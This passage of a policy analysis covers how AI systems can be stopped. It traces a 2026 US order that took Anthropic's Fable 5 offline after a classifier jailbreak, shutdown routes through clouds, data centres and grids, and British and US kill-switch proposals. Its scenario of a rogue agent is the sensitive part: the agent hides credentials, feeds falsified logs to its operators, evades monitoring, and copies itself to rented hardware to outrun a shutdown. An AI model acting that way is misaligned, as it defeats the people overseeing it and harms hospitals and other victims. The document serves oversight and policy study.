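One remedy is to let developers stop whenever they like but require an outsider's consent to restart. The New York Stock Exchange has a version of this, in which a broker's clearing firm can have a say in lifting a block. For AI, the reviewer would need enough access and time to test the repairs properly. METR expected a full investigation of the Hugging Face attack to take weeks or months, whereas OpenAI's September pause lasted eleven days. If outside approval made every pause much longer, developers might hesitate to start one, especially if their rivals could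 keep training.

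## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. By about ten that evening, nobody in the world could use Fable 5, the public model. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June. The government decided when this pause began and ended, whereas AI developers made those decisions themselves in pauses later that summer.

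Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and block those that seem to ask for help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of vetted partners for defensive security work. The government feared that anyone who bypassed Fable 5's classifiers would have access to Mythos 5's hacking ability.

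### From a phone call to a legal order

The warning came from Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and one of the cloud companies that sell its models. Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its classifiers. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies mostly on unnamed sources from both sides, reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

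On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The models stayed up, and the letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

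The best record of what happened next is a log by the programmer Simon Willison. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) describes a script that sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute. The model replied at 9:58 pm, but at 9:59 the script got an error message recommending Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

9:59 pm − 5:21 pm = 4 hours 38 minutes

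This is how long Anthropic took to carry out an order, as one customer experienced it. It doesn't include the time needed to detect a dangerous model, because Amazon had done that before Thursday evening. It probably overstates how long the technical shutdown takes, because Anthropic spent part of the time on other things. Its executives were still talking to the administration after they learned that restrictions were coming, and the error message already linked to a public statement.

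A complete measure of the time to stop would start when the harmful activity began, but neither side has described an attack that used Amazon's method. Counting from the government's call at 1 pm, the stop took nine hours, and nearly half of that passed before Anthropic had a binding order.

### Why an order about foreign nationals cut off everyone

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls, which govern what US companies may send abroad. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for a particular export, without first publishing a draft rule or inviting comments. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The letter was therefore a convenient stop order when the government had no emergency power designed for AI.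 Members of Congress have since proposed creating one.

The letter required a licence to send either model out of the United States, to move it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a foreign person inside the United States, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The last is called a "deemed export". A company that gives controlled technology to a German engineer in Chicago, for example, is treated as having exported it to Germany. The restriction covered anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including Anthropic employees. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance.

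Anthropic already kept its most advanced models from foreign adversaries, but it couldn't tell which of its other users were foreign nationals. A German engineer in Chicago, for example, would have an American internet address and probably use an American employer's account. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" and that the order applied immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

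Many people also use a model through third-party software, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned its clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A foreign employee could reach Fable 5 through a sales platform or coding tool without logging in to Anthropic, so a nationality check at Anthropic's login page would have been inadequate.

Anthropic might have kept serving a few American organisations that could vouch for every user, but with a few hours to act and criminal penalties to avoid, it had good reason to switch everything off. Reddie (2026) says in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, which is possible.

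### Is using a model an export?

Customers use Fable 5 remotely and never receive its weights. BIS had long treated such access as outside its authority. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS concluded that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that authority.

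Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers, so giving it access would amount to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the readable source code from it. If the chance of laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing that version a deemed export, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make access to a model one.

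Rozenshtein also considers the theory that the model's answers are the export. The rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But the letter, which Bloomberg published the day after his article appeared, restricted the models and didn't specify any dangerous answers. This theory would better support a narrower order against particular kinds of output.

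The worldwide scope is also hard to justify. The letter cites two legal grounds. One concerns the risk of diversion to military intelligence in a limited group of countries, including China and Russia, yet the restriction applied equally to a Canadian lawyer. The other ground allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power.

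Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later. Although the legal authority for the order was doubtful, it took the model offline quickly because Anthropic complied before disputing it.

### How the stop reached cloud platforms and resellers

Anthropic could shut down the services it ran itself, but it also sold Fable 5 through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. AWS customers could use either Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, or Amazon Bedrock, which Amazon operates (AWS, 2026).

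Anthropic needed Amazon's help to cut off access through Bedrock. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), a copy of an AWS status notice on an outage-tracking site, shows that Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions. AWS posted the notice at 9:26 pm, 33 minutes before Willison lost access through Anthropic's own service. Amazon, which had reported the problem, was carrying out part of the stop, though at Anthropic's request.

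Some customers use a gateway, a service that passes requests to models from several companies. A gateway has no copies of the models, so it loses access to a model when the service behind that model closes. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) records that requests to Fable 5 through the web-hosting company Netlify were failing by 4:25 am on 13 June because Anthropic had suspended the model. Another hosting company, Vercel, announced in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it had suspended access for all users to comply with the government's directive.

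| Platform | Access cut (Eastern time) | Access restored |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | 9:59 pm on 12 June, for Willison | 1 July |
| Amazon Bedrock | Notice at 9:26 pm on 12 June; exact cut-off unknown | Working on 1 July |
| Vercel's gateway | Announced; time unknown | 1 July |
| Netlify's gateway | Failing by 4:25 am on 13 June | Announced; date unknown |
| Google Cloud | Time unknown | Soon after 1 July; exact date unknown |
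| Microsoft Foundry | Time unknown | Soon after 1 July; exact date unknown |

Access also returned in stages. On 30 June Anthropic promised to restore the model on its own services the next day and on the three cloud platforms "as quickly as possible". Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that the model was working again on Bedrock on 1 July, and Zheng (2026) announced its return to Vercel the same day in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*. *Fable's Return and Fallout* says the model returned to all three cloud platforms soon after 1 July but gives no exact dates. Netlify announced the model's return to its own service in *Claude Fable 5 reactivated in AI Gateway*.

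Status notices are poor evidence of when a stop ends. Netlify marked its incident "resolved" on 15 June, more than two weeks before Anthropic made the model available again. A regulator checking a stop order would do better to copy Willison and send test requests to every platform. These tests would show only whether a platform was answering its customers, since someone could still be running the model privately.

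### One country's order took effect worldwide

When Fable 5 launched, Amazon Bedrock offered it from data centres in Northern Virginia and Stockholm, according to AWS. The US order therefore ended a service running in Sweden, and Sweden had no part in the decision. The Commerce Department needed no agreement with another government because it had authority over Anthropic, which could have the model withdrawn everywhere.

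The letter bound one American company and its two models, so it fell short of a cross-border stop. A foreign developer with an equally capable model could have carried on. This limit hardly mattered to anyone who relied on Fable 5. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", and IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes calls for countries to depend less on foreign technology.

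*The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) argues that Europeans shouldn't interpret the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them, because it may have reflected a legitimate security concern. Christakis is probably right about the motive, since Americans lost access too. But a European hospital or bank that plans to rely on an American model still has to consider that the US government can end the service within hours, for whatever reason.

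### Was the danger serious enough?

Government officials told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026) that Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable's defences that gave access to the full hacking ability of Anthropic's more advanced model. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein. On this account, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and used export controls only when the company refused.

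Anthropic disputes both the alleged danger and the alleged refusal. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call consisted only of a demand to remove Fable 5, without details, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a company can offer to investigate a flaw while refusing to withdraw the product in the meantime.

Anthropic's initial review found that the method had revealed a few minor flaws that were already publicly known. The company later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

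These tests are good evidence that existing models could produce Amazon's examples. They are weaker evidence that the method couldn't have produced something worse, and Anthropic had its product's reputation at stake in the results. But Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who heads Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, agreed with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter supporting Anthropic. The government has not published evidence to answer them.

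Anthropic argued more broadly that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak, a technique for getting round its safeguards, would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if regulators applied the standard to everyone. No company can currently prevent every jailbreak, so a rule that strict would stop almost any release. But the administration had a narrower standard in mind. An official told Axios that other models didn't reach Mythos's level of danger. Under that standard, a jailbreak would matter only in a model with exceptional hacking ability, and most new models could still be released.

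The jailbreak apparently didn't release the exceptional ability, which weakens the government's case. If it had, a temporary stop would have been much easier to defend, even before anyone used that ability in an attack.

Suspicion about motives made the dispute harder to settle. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Neither fact proves that Commerce acted out of revenge, but Anthropic would have had less reason to suspect it if the conditions for issuing such an order had been published.

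In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks and denied that it was based on a phone call. He said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for assessment. He also confirmed that other departments hadn't formally reviewed the order, because the law didn't require it. Skipping that review saves time in an emergency but removes a chance to question the evidence.

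### Who set the terms for restarting

The letter had no end date and would stay in force until BIS replaced or cancelled it, so Anthropic could not restart just by fixing the problem. The company could apply for licences, but the restrictions ended through negotiations that took more than two weeks.

The Commerce Department first relaxed the order for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees to use it, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government could check a list of organisations much more easily than millions of anonymous customers, which may explain why it started with Mythos.

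Fable 5 stayed offline until Lutnick wrote in a letter of 30 June that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own measurement, blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The same model returned with this classifier, which also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic sent these requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

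The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Commerce acted after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic's own list includes:

- giving designated government partners early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release
- telling the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
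- providing staff and computing power for joint security research
- working towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Most of these commitments concern future models and have little to do with Amazon's technique. Anthropic describes the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it isn't clear which items Commerce demanded. Neither side has published a test that the new classifier had to pass. Lutnick made the final decision, but Commerce and Anthropic negotiated the terms in private, with Commerce seeking more access and Anthropic trying to get its product back.

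An outside body checked the repair, which did not happen in the developers' own pauses later that summer. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is reassuring about the restart but raises doubts about the original order, since by this account the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that Commerce had considered inadequate. CAISI is part of Commerce, which had to make the decision, so its work was independent of Anthropic but not of Lutnick.

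Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks, so that future decisions are less arbitrary. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure. A scale like this could become a usable trigger for stop orders, although a government would be unwise to let the companies it regulates do all the scoring.

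On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, without a formal rule requiring it. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the administration's voluntary process for new models. That threat leaves companies little real choice about following the process.

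### Copies beyond reach and a developer that refuses

Anthropic knew where its commercial service was running, so withdrawing it was easier than OpenAI's ten-day search in July for copies of its research model. The letter could not have stopped other people from running stolen or published copies of Fable's weights.

The letter also did not affect rival models. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that reproduced the exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests, and it remained available throughout. If the demonstration was as dangerous as the government believed, taking Fable 5 offline removed only one way of producing it.

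Commerce also didn't have to force anyone to comply. Anthropic resisted a request on Friday afternoon to withdraw the model, but it obeyed the binding order that evening despite disagreeing with it. Another developer might have kept the model running while its lawyers negotiated, or gone to court with a respectable argument that remote access isn't an export. Commerce could have threatened penalties, but it couldn't shut the model down itself. It would have needed a court, or a cloud company willing to cut off the model against the developer's wishes. Amazon revoked access on Bedrock because Anthropic asked it to, so the episode doesn't show what Amazon would have done if Anthropic had asked it to keep the model running.

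## Cutting off compute: cloud accounts, data centres and electricity

When the US government ordered Fable 5 offline in June, Anthropic switched the model off itself. If a developer refuses such an order, or has lost control of the copy doing the harm, officials have to turn to whoever runs or powers the machines. A cloud company can close the account, a data-centre operator can shut down some or all of the site, and an electricity company can disconnect the site from the grid.

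*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut a data centre's electricity fast enough to stop an escaped AI system. It also found that the system might keep running even if the power were cut.

### A ladder with six rungs

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, with the costliest and least precise at the end.

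| Rung | Action | Who takes it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, or revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer doesn't control |
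| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Companies that carry internet traffic, internet exchanges, colocation operators | Many private parties have to block every route, and the legal powers are ill-suited, untested or both |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent reaches computers outside US jurisdiction |

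Agents have already shown some ability to defeat the first two rungs. During testing they may have evaded monitoring, and they have acquired and used credentials that their operators didn't know about.

Rung 6 matters only if the others fail. The developer might be unwilling or unable to act, the system might have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people might not agree in time that the system was out of control. These four failures are not independent, because a capable system could deceive the people who would order a shutdown, feed them false readings and take over the software that would carry out the order. That would be a common-cause failure, like the missing price that disabled two of Citigroup's checks in 2022, except that a person or the system itself would be trying to cause it.

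The ladder is less useful for deciding when each party should act. A data-centre operator who knows which machines an agent is using may be able to act faster than the developer, and waiting for each step to fail before trying the next would delay stopping the agent.

### An agent on leased hardware

The paper illustrates the problem with an invented case. A developer licenses the weights of a frontier model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further to carry out commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, which houses computers for many companies. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the agent or the hardware.

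Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so no complete list of its access exists. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It adapts faster than the defenders can respond, and it gives the firm falsified logs that show nothing wrong.

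This rules out the first three rungs, because the firm's monitoring has failed, nobody knows all the credentials to revoke, and the developer can't reach the model. At the fourth rung, the data-centre operator still has physical control of the machines, but it has little reason to shut them down while its customer pays its bills and reports no trouble. A hospital under attack would know about the intrusion but not which data centre it came from. Hugging Face was in much the same position for a week in July.

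Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderately dangerous system, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. The law matters most when an agent is dangerous enough to justify a shutdown but not so dangerous that everyone stops asking who has the authority. That seems right, and it also makes the paper's conclusion more modest, since someone willing to disregard the law could probably still unplug a rogue AI.

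The example also assumes that the agent can't quickly move elsewhere. Cutting the power is useful only if:

stop time < time the agent needs to re-establish itself on other machines

Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, says an AI system could also contact a cloud company and arrange to run on rented hardware. The person paying the bill might not know it was there, and its original developer would have nothing to switch off.

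How quickly an agent could do this depends on whether the model has to move with the harness. A frontier model needs many suitable chips, and somebody usually charges for them, so a compute provider has more chances to notice or refuse.

### What a cloud company can do today

A cloud company can stop an AI agent in several ways that are much narrower than cutting the power. It can revoke the credentials the agent uses to reach a particular service, which doesn't affect the customer's other work but fails if the agent has another set. It can cut a machine's network connections but leave it switched on, so that investigators can examine what was running. Or it can suspend the whole account, which is simpler when nobody knows which of the customer's machines are involved, but also stops the customer's legitimate work.

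The largest cloud providers' standard contracts give them wide discretion to suspend customers. Under Amazon Web Services' customer agreement, as it stood in 2024, Amazon could suspend a customer as soon as it gave notice if it determined that the customer's use posed a security risk to its services or to any third party. It could also suspend a customer whose use might harm other customers' systems, expose Amazon to liability or be fraudulent. It didn't have to get a court order or give the customer time to fix the problem.

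Google Cloud's standard terms of the same period were a little more cautious. When a customer broke its acceptable-use policy, Google would ask the customer to fix the violation and could suspend the service if they hadn't done so within 24 hours. An agent can do a lot in 24 hours, so Google would want to use a separate clause that allowed immediate suspension on grounds including suspected unauthorised access and threats to Google's network or other customers.

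In the Brown example, these terms would probably give either company grounds to act once it knew about the agent. However, large AI developers may negotiate different contracts, and the terms allow a company to suspend an account without requiring it to. A cloud company that suspends the wrong customer loses business and may interrupt services that thousands of people use, while the harm from doing nothing falls mostly on strangers.

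Amazon acted at Anthropic's request in the Fable 5 suspension, so the case didn't test how a provider would weigh those risks. An exchange's kill switch avoids some of this hesitation by acting on a limit the trading firm chose beforehand. Cloud companies set quotas on how many machines a customer can rent, but these limit only the amount of computing, and even a small amount can do a lot of damage.

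### What the provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that governments use compute providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to look for money laundering. Providers would secure their own systems, keep records, verify what customers were doing and enforce the rules against customers who broke them.

Providers could do some of this without reading customers' data. They already know who is paying, which chips the customer is using and for how long. Heim and colleagues argued that such information could reveal how much computing a job had used and whether it was large-scale training or inference. This would help a government check whether someone was secretly training a very large model, because using thousands of chips together for weeks looks very different from ordinary computing, such as running an online shop.

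An agent attack is much less conspicuous because it consists of inference, which ordinary customers also run all day. An agent sending fraudulent invoices could use the same chips for the same number of hours as one sending genuine invoices. Inspecting the content might reveal the difference, but customers expect privacy and often encrypt their data. This may help explain why no cloud company is on record as noticing the July attack on Hugging Face.

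Checking customers' identities has limits too. The hypothetical firm in the Brown example had a verified billing relationship, and the agent hid behind it. More thorough checks when the firm opened its account would only have confirmed that it was a real business.

The Brown ladder, to which Robert Trager contributed after co-writing the 2024 proposal, assigns detection only to developers and deployers. A provider can help more once a developer, deployer or victim gives it a lead. From a single internet address, it may be able to identify the account, list the customer's other machines and look for accounts with the same payment details. That could locate the agent, but the provider's ability to stop it then depends on someone else detecting it first.

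### Why disconnecting the grid may not be enough

Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of physically locating the agent, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

An escaped AI system is hard to locate partly because running a model takes far less computing than training it. The data centres that could run the system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have trained it. An agent may also use several of them, which leaves what Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) calls "no single plug to pull".

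Even if a government order disconnects the right building from the grid, data centres prepare for power cuts. Batteries typically carry the load for a short time while generators start, just as they would if a storm had cut the power.

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. In the summer of 2025, a fire knocked out an electrical substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, in an area known as Data Center Alley. The data centres it served ran on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*. Cutting the grid connection can therefore take days to have any effect, which makes it a poor way to stop an agent that can copy itself in the meantime.

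Rung 6 is meant for an operator who won't cooperate, and backup power lets that operator keep refusing. The government could order the operator to switch off the generators as well, but an operator willing to do that could have shut down the agent's machines in the first place.

US emergency electricity law is designed to keep power flowing. On 18 May 2026 the energy secretary authorised PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, to direct data centres to run their backup generators as a last resort when blackouts threatened. Gibson Dunn's *DOE's Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers' Backup Power* explains that he acted under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets him require the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity.

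A similar order for Texas, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01*, based its emergency on a sudden increase in demand, shortages "and other causes". A rogue AI could arguably be one of those other causes, which would help establish an emergency, but the secretary would still be using a power to make electricity available in order to cut it off. Colgan and colleagues found no swift, lawful route to a power shutdown.

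In January 2026, the energy secretary said that 35 gigawatts of backup capacity stood unused at data centres and other facilities across the country (Bloomberg Government, *US Calls on Data Centers to Prepare Backup Power Ahead of Storm*, 2026). That is roughly the output of 35 traditional nuclear reactors. The orders are encouraging in one respect, because they show that grid operators can have a way to send emergency instructions to data centres. The same channel could carry orders to stop a site's generators under an AI shutdown law, though Congress would have to create the authority.

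Colgan and colleagues think that, for now, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. US judges can issue temporary orders quickly in urgent cases, but somebody first has to identify the building and the responsible company, gather evidence and persuade the judge. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) reports that an agent might copy itself elsewhere during the delay.

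The white paper also criticises current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. Its analysis covers only the United States. In Britain, members of both houses of Parliament have drafted a power that deals more fully with how to carry out a stop.

### Britain's proposed last-resort power

In 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding a shutdown power to a cybersecurity bill, with support from Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow later regulations under which the Secretary of State, the responsible government minister, could direct the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system that a data centre used or deployed.

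The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that all three of these conditions held:

- the security or operation of a relevant computer network was compromised
- an AI system used or deployed by a data centre had caused or contributed to this
- the compromise posed a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk would mean a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life. This threshold is quite high, but the minister could act before people were hurt. It covers both AI systems used by criminals and those acting autonomously, so officials wouldn't have to decide which they were facing.

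The regulations would require data-centre operators to install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown, maintain secure communications with the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, an operator would have to report the incident and take measures to prevent a recurrence before resuming operations. Failure to meet these requirements would be a criminal offence.

These duties address several of the problems in the Brown paper. A shutdown from inside the building can include the generators, and an exercise can reveal an out-of-date phone number before an emergency. The regulations could also let officials close the premises and turn off systems themselves if the minister reasonably believed that an operator was breaking the rules or was about to. This would work better against an unwilling operator than cutting its grid connection. The amendment requires a review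 before a data centre "is allowed to resume operations" but doesn't say who would give permission.

The minister would have to explain a shutdown direction to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each house. An operator could ask the High Court to confirm, vary or cancel requirements, or to order compensation. This would happen after the stop, so it wouldn't slow an urgent shutdown. But the amendment provides this right only when officials use their enforcement powers. An operator that obeyed the original direction would have no express right to apply, although it could presumably seek ordinary judicial review. It's odd that an operator suspected of an offence would have a clearer route to court than one that complied.

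Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron put forward an expanded version in the House of Lords. This version, printed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would extend the duties to companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale and make breaches punishable by up to two years in prison. It seems to contain a drafting error, because it inserts the penalties as subsection 6 and moves the enforcement powers to subsection 7, but the right to apply to the High Court still refers to powers under subsection 6. Parliament could easily correct this, and would need to for the safeguard to cover the enforcement powers.

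The two versions also differ in which AI systems they cover. The Commons amendment covers systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. An unreleased research model, like the one behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, would probably fall outside it. The Lords version covers an emergency caused by any AI system operating from a data centre. The minister could then close the data centre, but could order the AI system alone to be shut down only if it was deployed on a substantial scale. For a dangerous internal model, this would leave closing the data centre as the only option of the two.

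### The government's refusal and the limits of a national switch

Clement-Jones called the powers a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could compromise national infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported that the government rejected the calls in September. Its full headline places those superintelligences in the US, implying that a British switch would not control the most powerful American systems.

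A power to close data centres in Britain could be useful even though a British minister could not close one in Virginia, because a foreign company's model may be running in Britain or an escaped agent may have rented machines there. The US government could not have stopped a Chinese model in June, but its order to Anthropic still took effect. A national power is worth having if enough dangerous systems run within its reach. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many would run in British data centres.

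A firm that depends on one foreign supplier is vulnerable to a shutdown whichever government orders it. ITPro's article argues that British firms need to reduce their reliance on foreign technology. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that in June MPs voted 255 to 77 against requiring a government strategy on digital sovereignty, which would have addressed this reliance.

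### Hospitals and other customers in the same building

The most serious objection to closing a data centre is that most of its customers may have nothing to do with the dangerous system. A colocation building might house both an agent's machines and a hospital's patient records. In the Brown example, the agent has also broken into hospital systems, so hospitals could be harmed by either the attack or the shutdown.

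In the Washington Examiner article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), the lawyers Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen oppose mandatory kill switches. Their title exaggerates the danger of most measures described here, such as suspending one account, but it isn't absurd as a warning about the widest shutdowns. In 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, small businesses and government offices. Closing a large data centre without warning could interrupt a similar mixture of services, though the number would depend on which customers used it and what backups they had.

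The harm also spreads beyond the building's direct customers. The Indian Express notes that power grids and financial systems are highly interconnected. For example, a bank may be able to switch to a second data centre while a payment company it relies on can't.

Narrower stops avoid much of this harm. If investigators know which machines an agent is using, the operator can isolate them and leave the hospital's records available. If they know only the account, suspending it affects one customer. These measures should nearly always come before closing a building, because a mistake does less harm and is quicker to reverse. But they depend on good information. An agent with undiscovered accounts can keep running after a narrow stop and may respond by moving or destroying evidence.

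Closing a whole facility is easiest to justify when officials know which building the AI is running in but not which machines, and the expected damage from waiting exceeds the damage to the facility's other customers. Officials can't judge that without knowing who those customers are. The British amendment doesn't require an inventory of essential customers or an attempt at a narrower shutdown first. It gives operators and providers the right to go to court, but doesn't mention customers who lose service, such as a hospital.

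That information could come from assessments under another of Kidron's amendments, which would let Ofcom, the communications regulator, bring a smaller data centre under the bill if an incident there would seriously affect the economy or society. Ofcom would consider the centre's customers and its connections to essential services. Kidron wants to protect such sites from failure, but the assessments would also show which ones a government should be most reluctant to close. Operators could use the assessments in emergency exercises to practise isolating one customer while keeping the critical ones online.

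Another way to limit the harm is to prepare a replacement. *Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* proposes shutting down a dangerous model and temporarily moving its users to a safer, weaker one. Regulators would require AI companies to have the fallback ready, much as they require hospitals to have backup power. Anthropic did something close to this when it recommended Opus 4.8 to customers who had lost Fable 5. The approach works well when the dangerous system is a popular service. It would not help a hospital that doesn't use the model but has lost the data centre that stores its records, which would need a second site.

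These preparations cost money every year and may never be used, so they are easy to postpone. But they would make a shutdown order more credible. When they know hospitals can switch to another site, governments have less reason to hesitate and data-centre operators have less reason to resist. Without such preparations, what a kill switch would shut off remains "dangerously unclear", as Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*.

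## Proposed US stop orders: two federal bills, a developer-held button and California's plan

The United States has no law written for stopping a dangerous AI system, so the Commerce Department used export controls when it wanted Fable 5 offline in June. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills to create such a law. One would give the power to stop AI systems to the Department of Homeland Security, and the other would give it to the Commerce Department. A Senate bill would require developers to build a kill switch and let them control it. In November, California's governor published a plan to give the state a stop power. None of these proposals is law.

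### Two bills from the same day

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026). The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at current cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others and had at least $500 million in revenue from it in the previous calendar year. These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend a single account and shut the system down.

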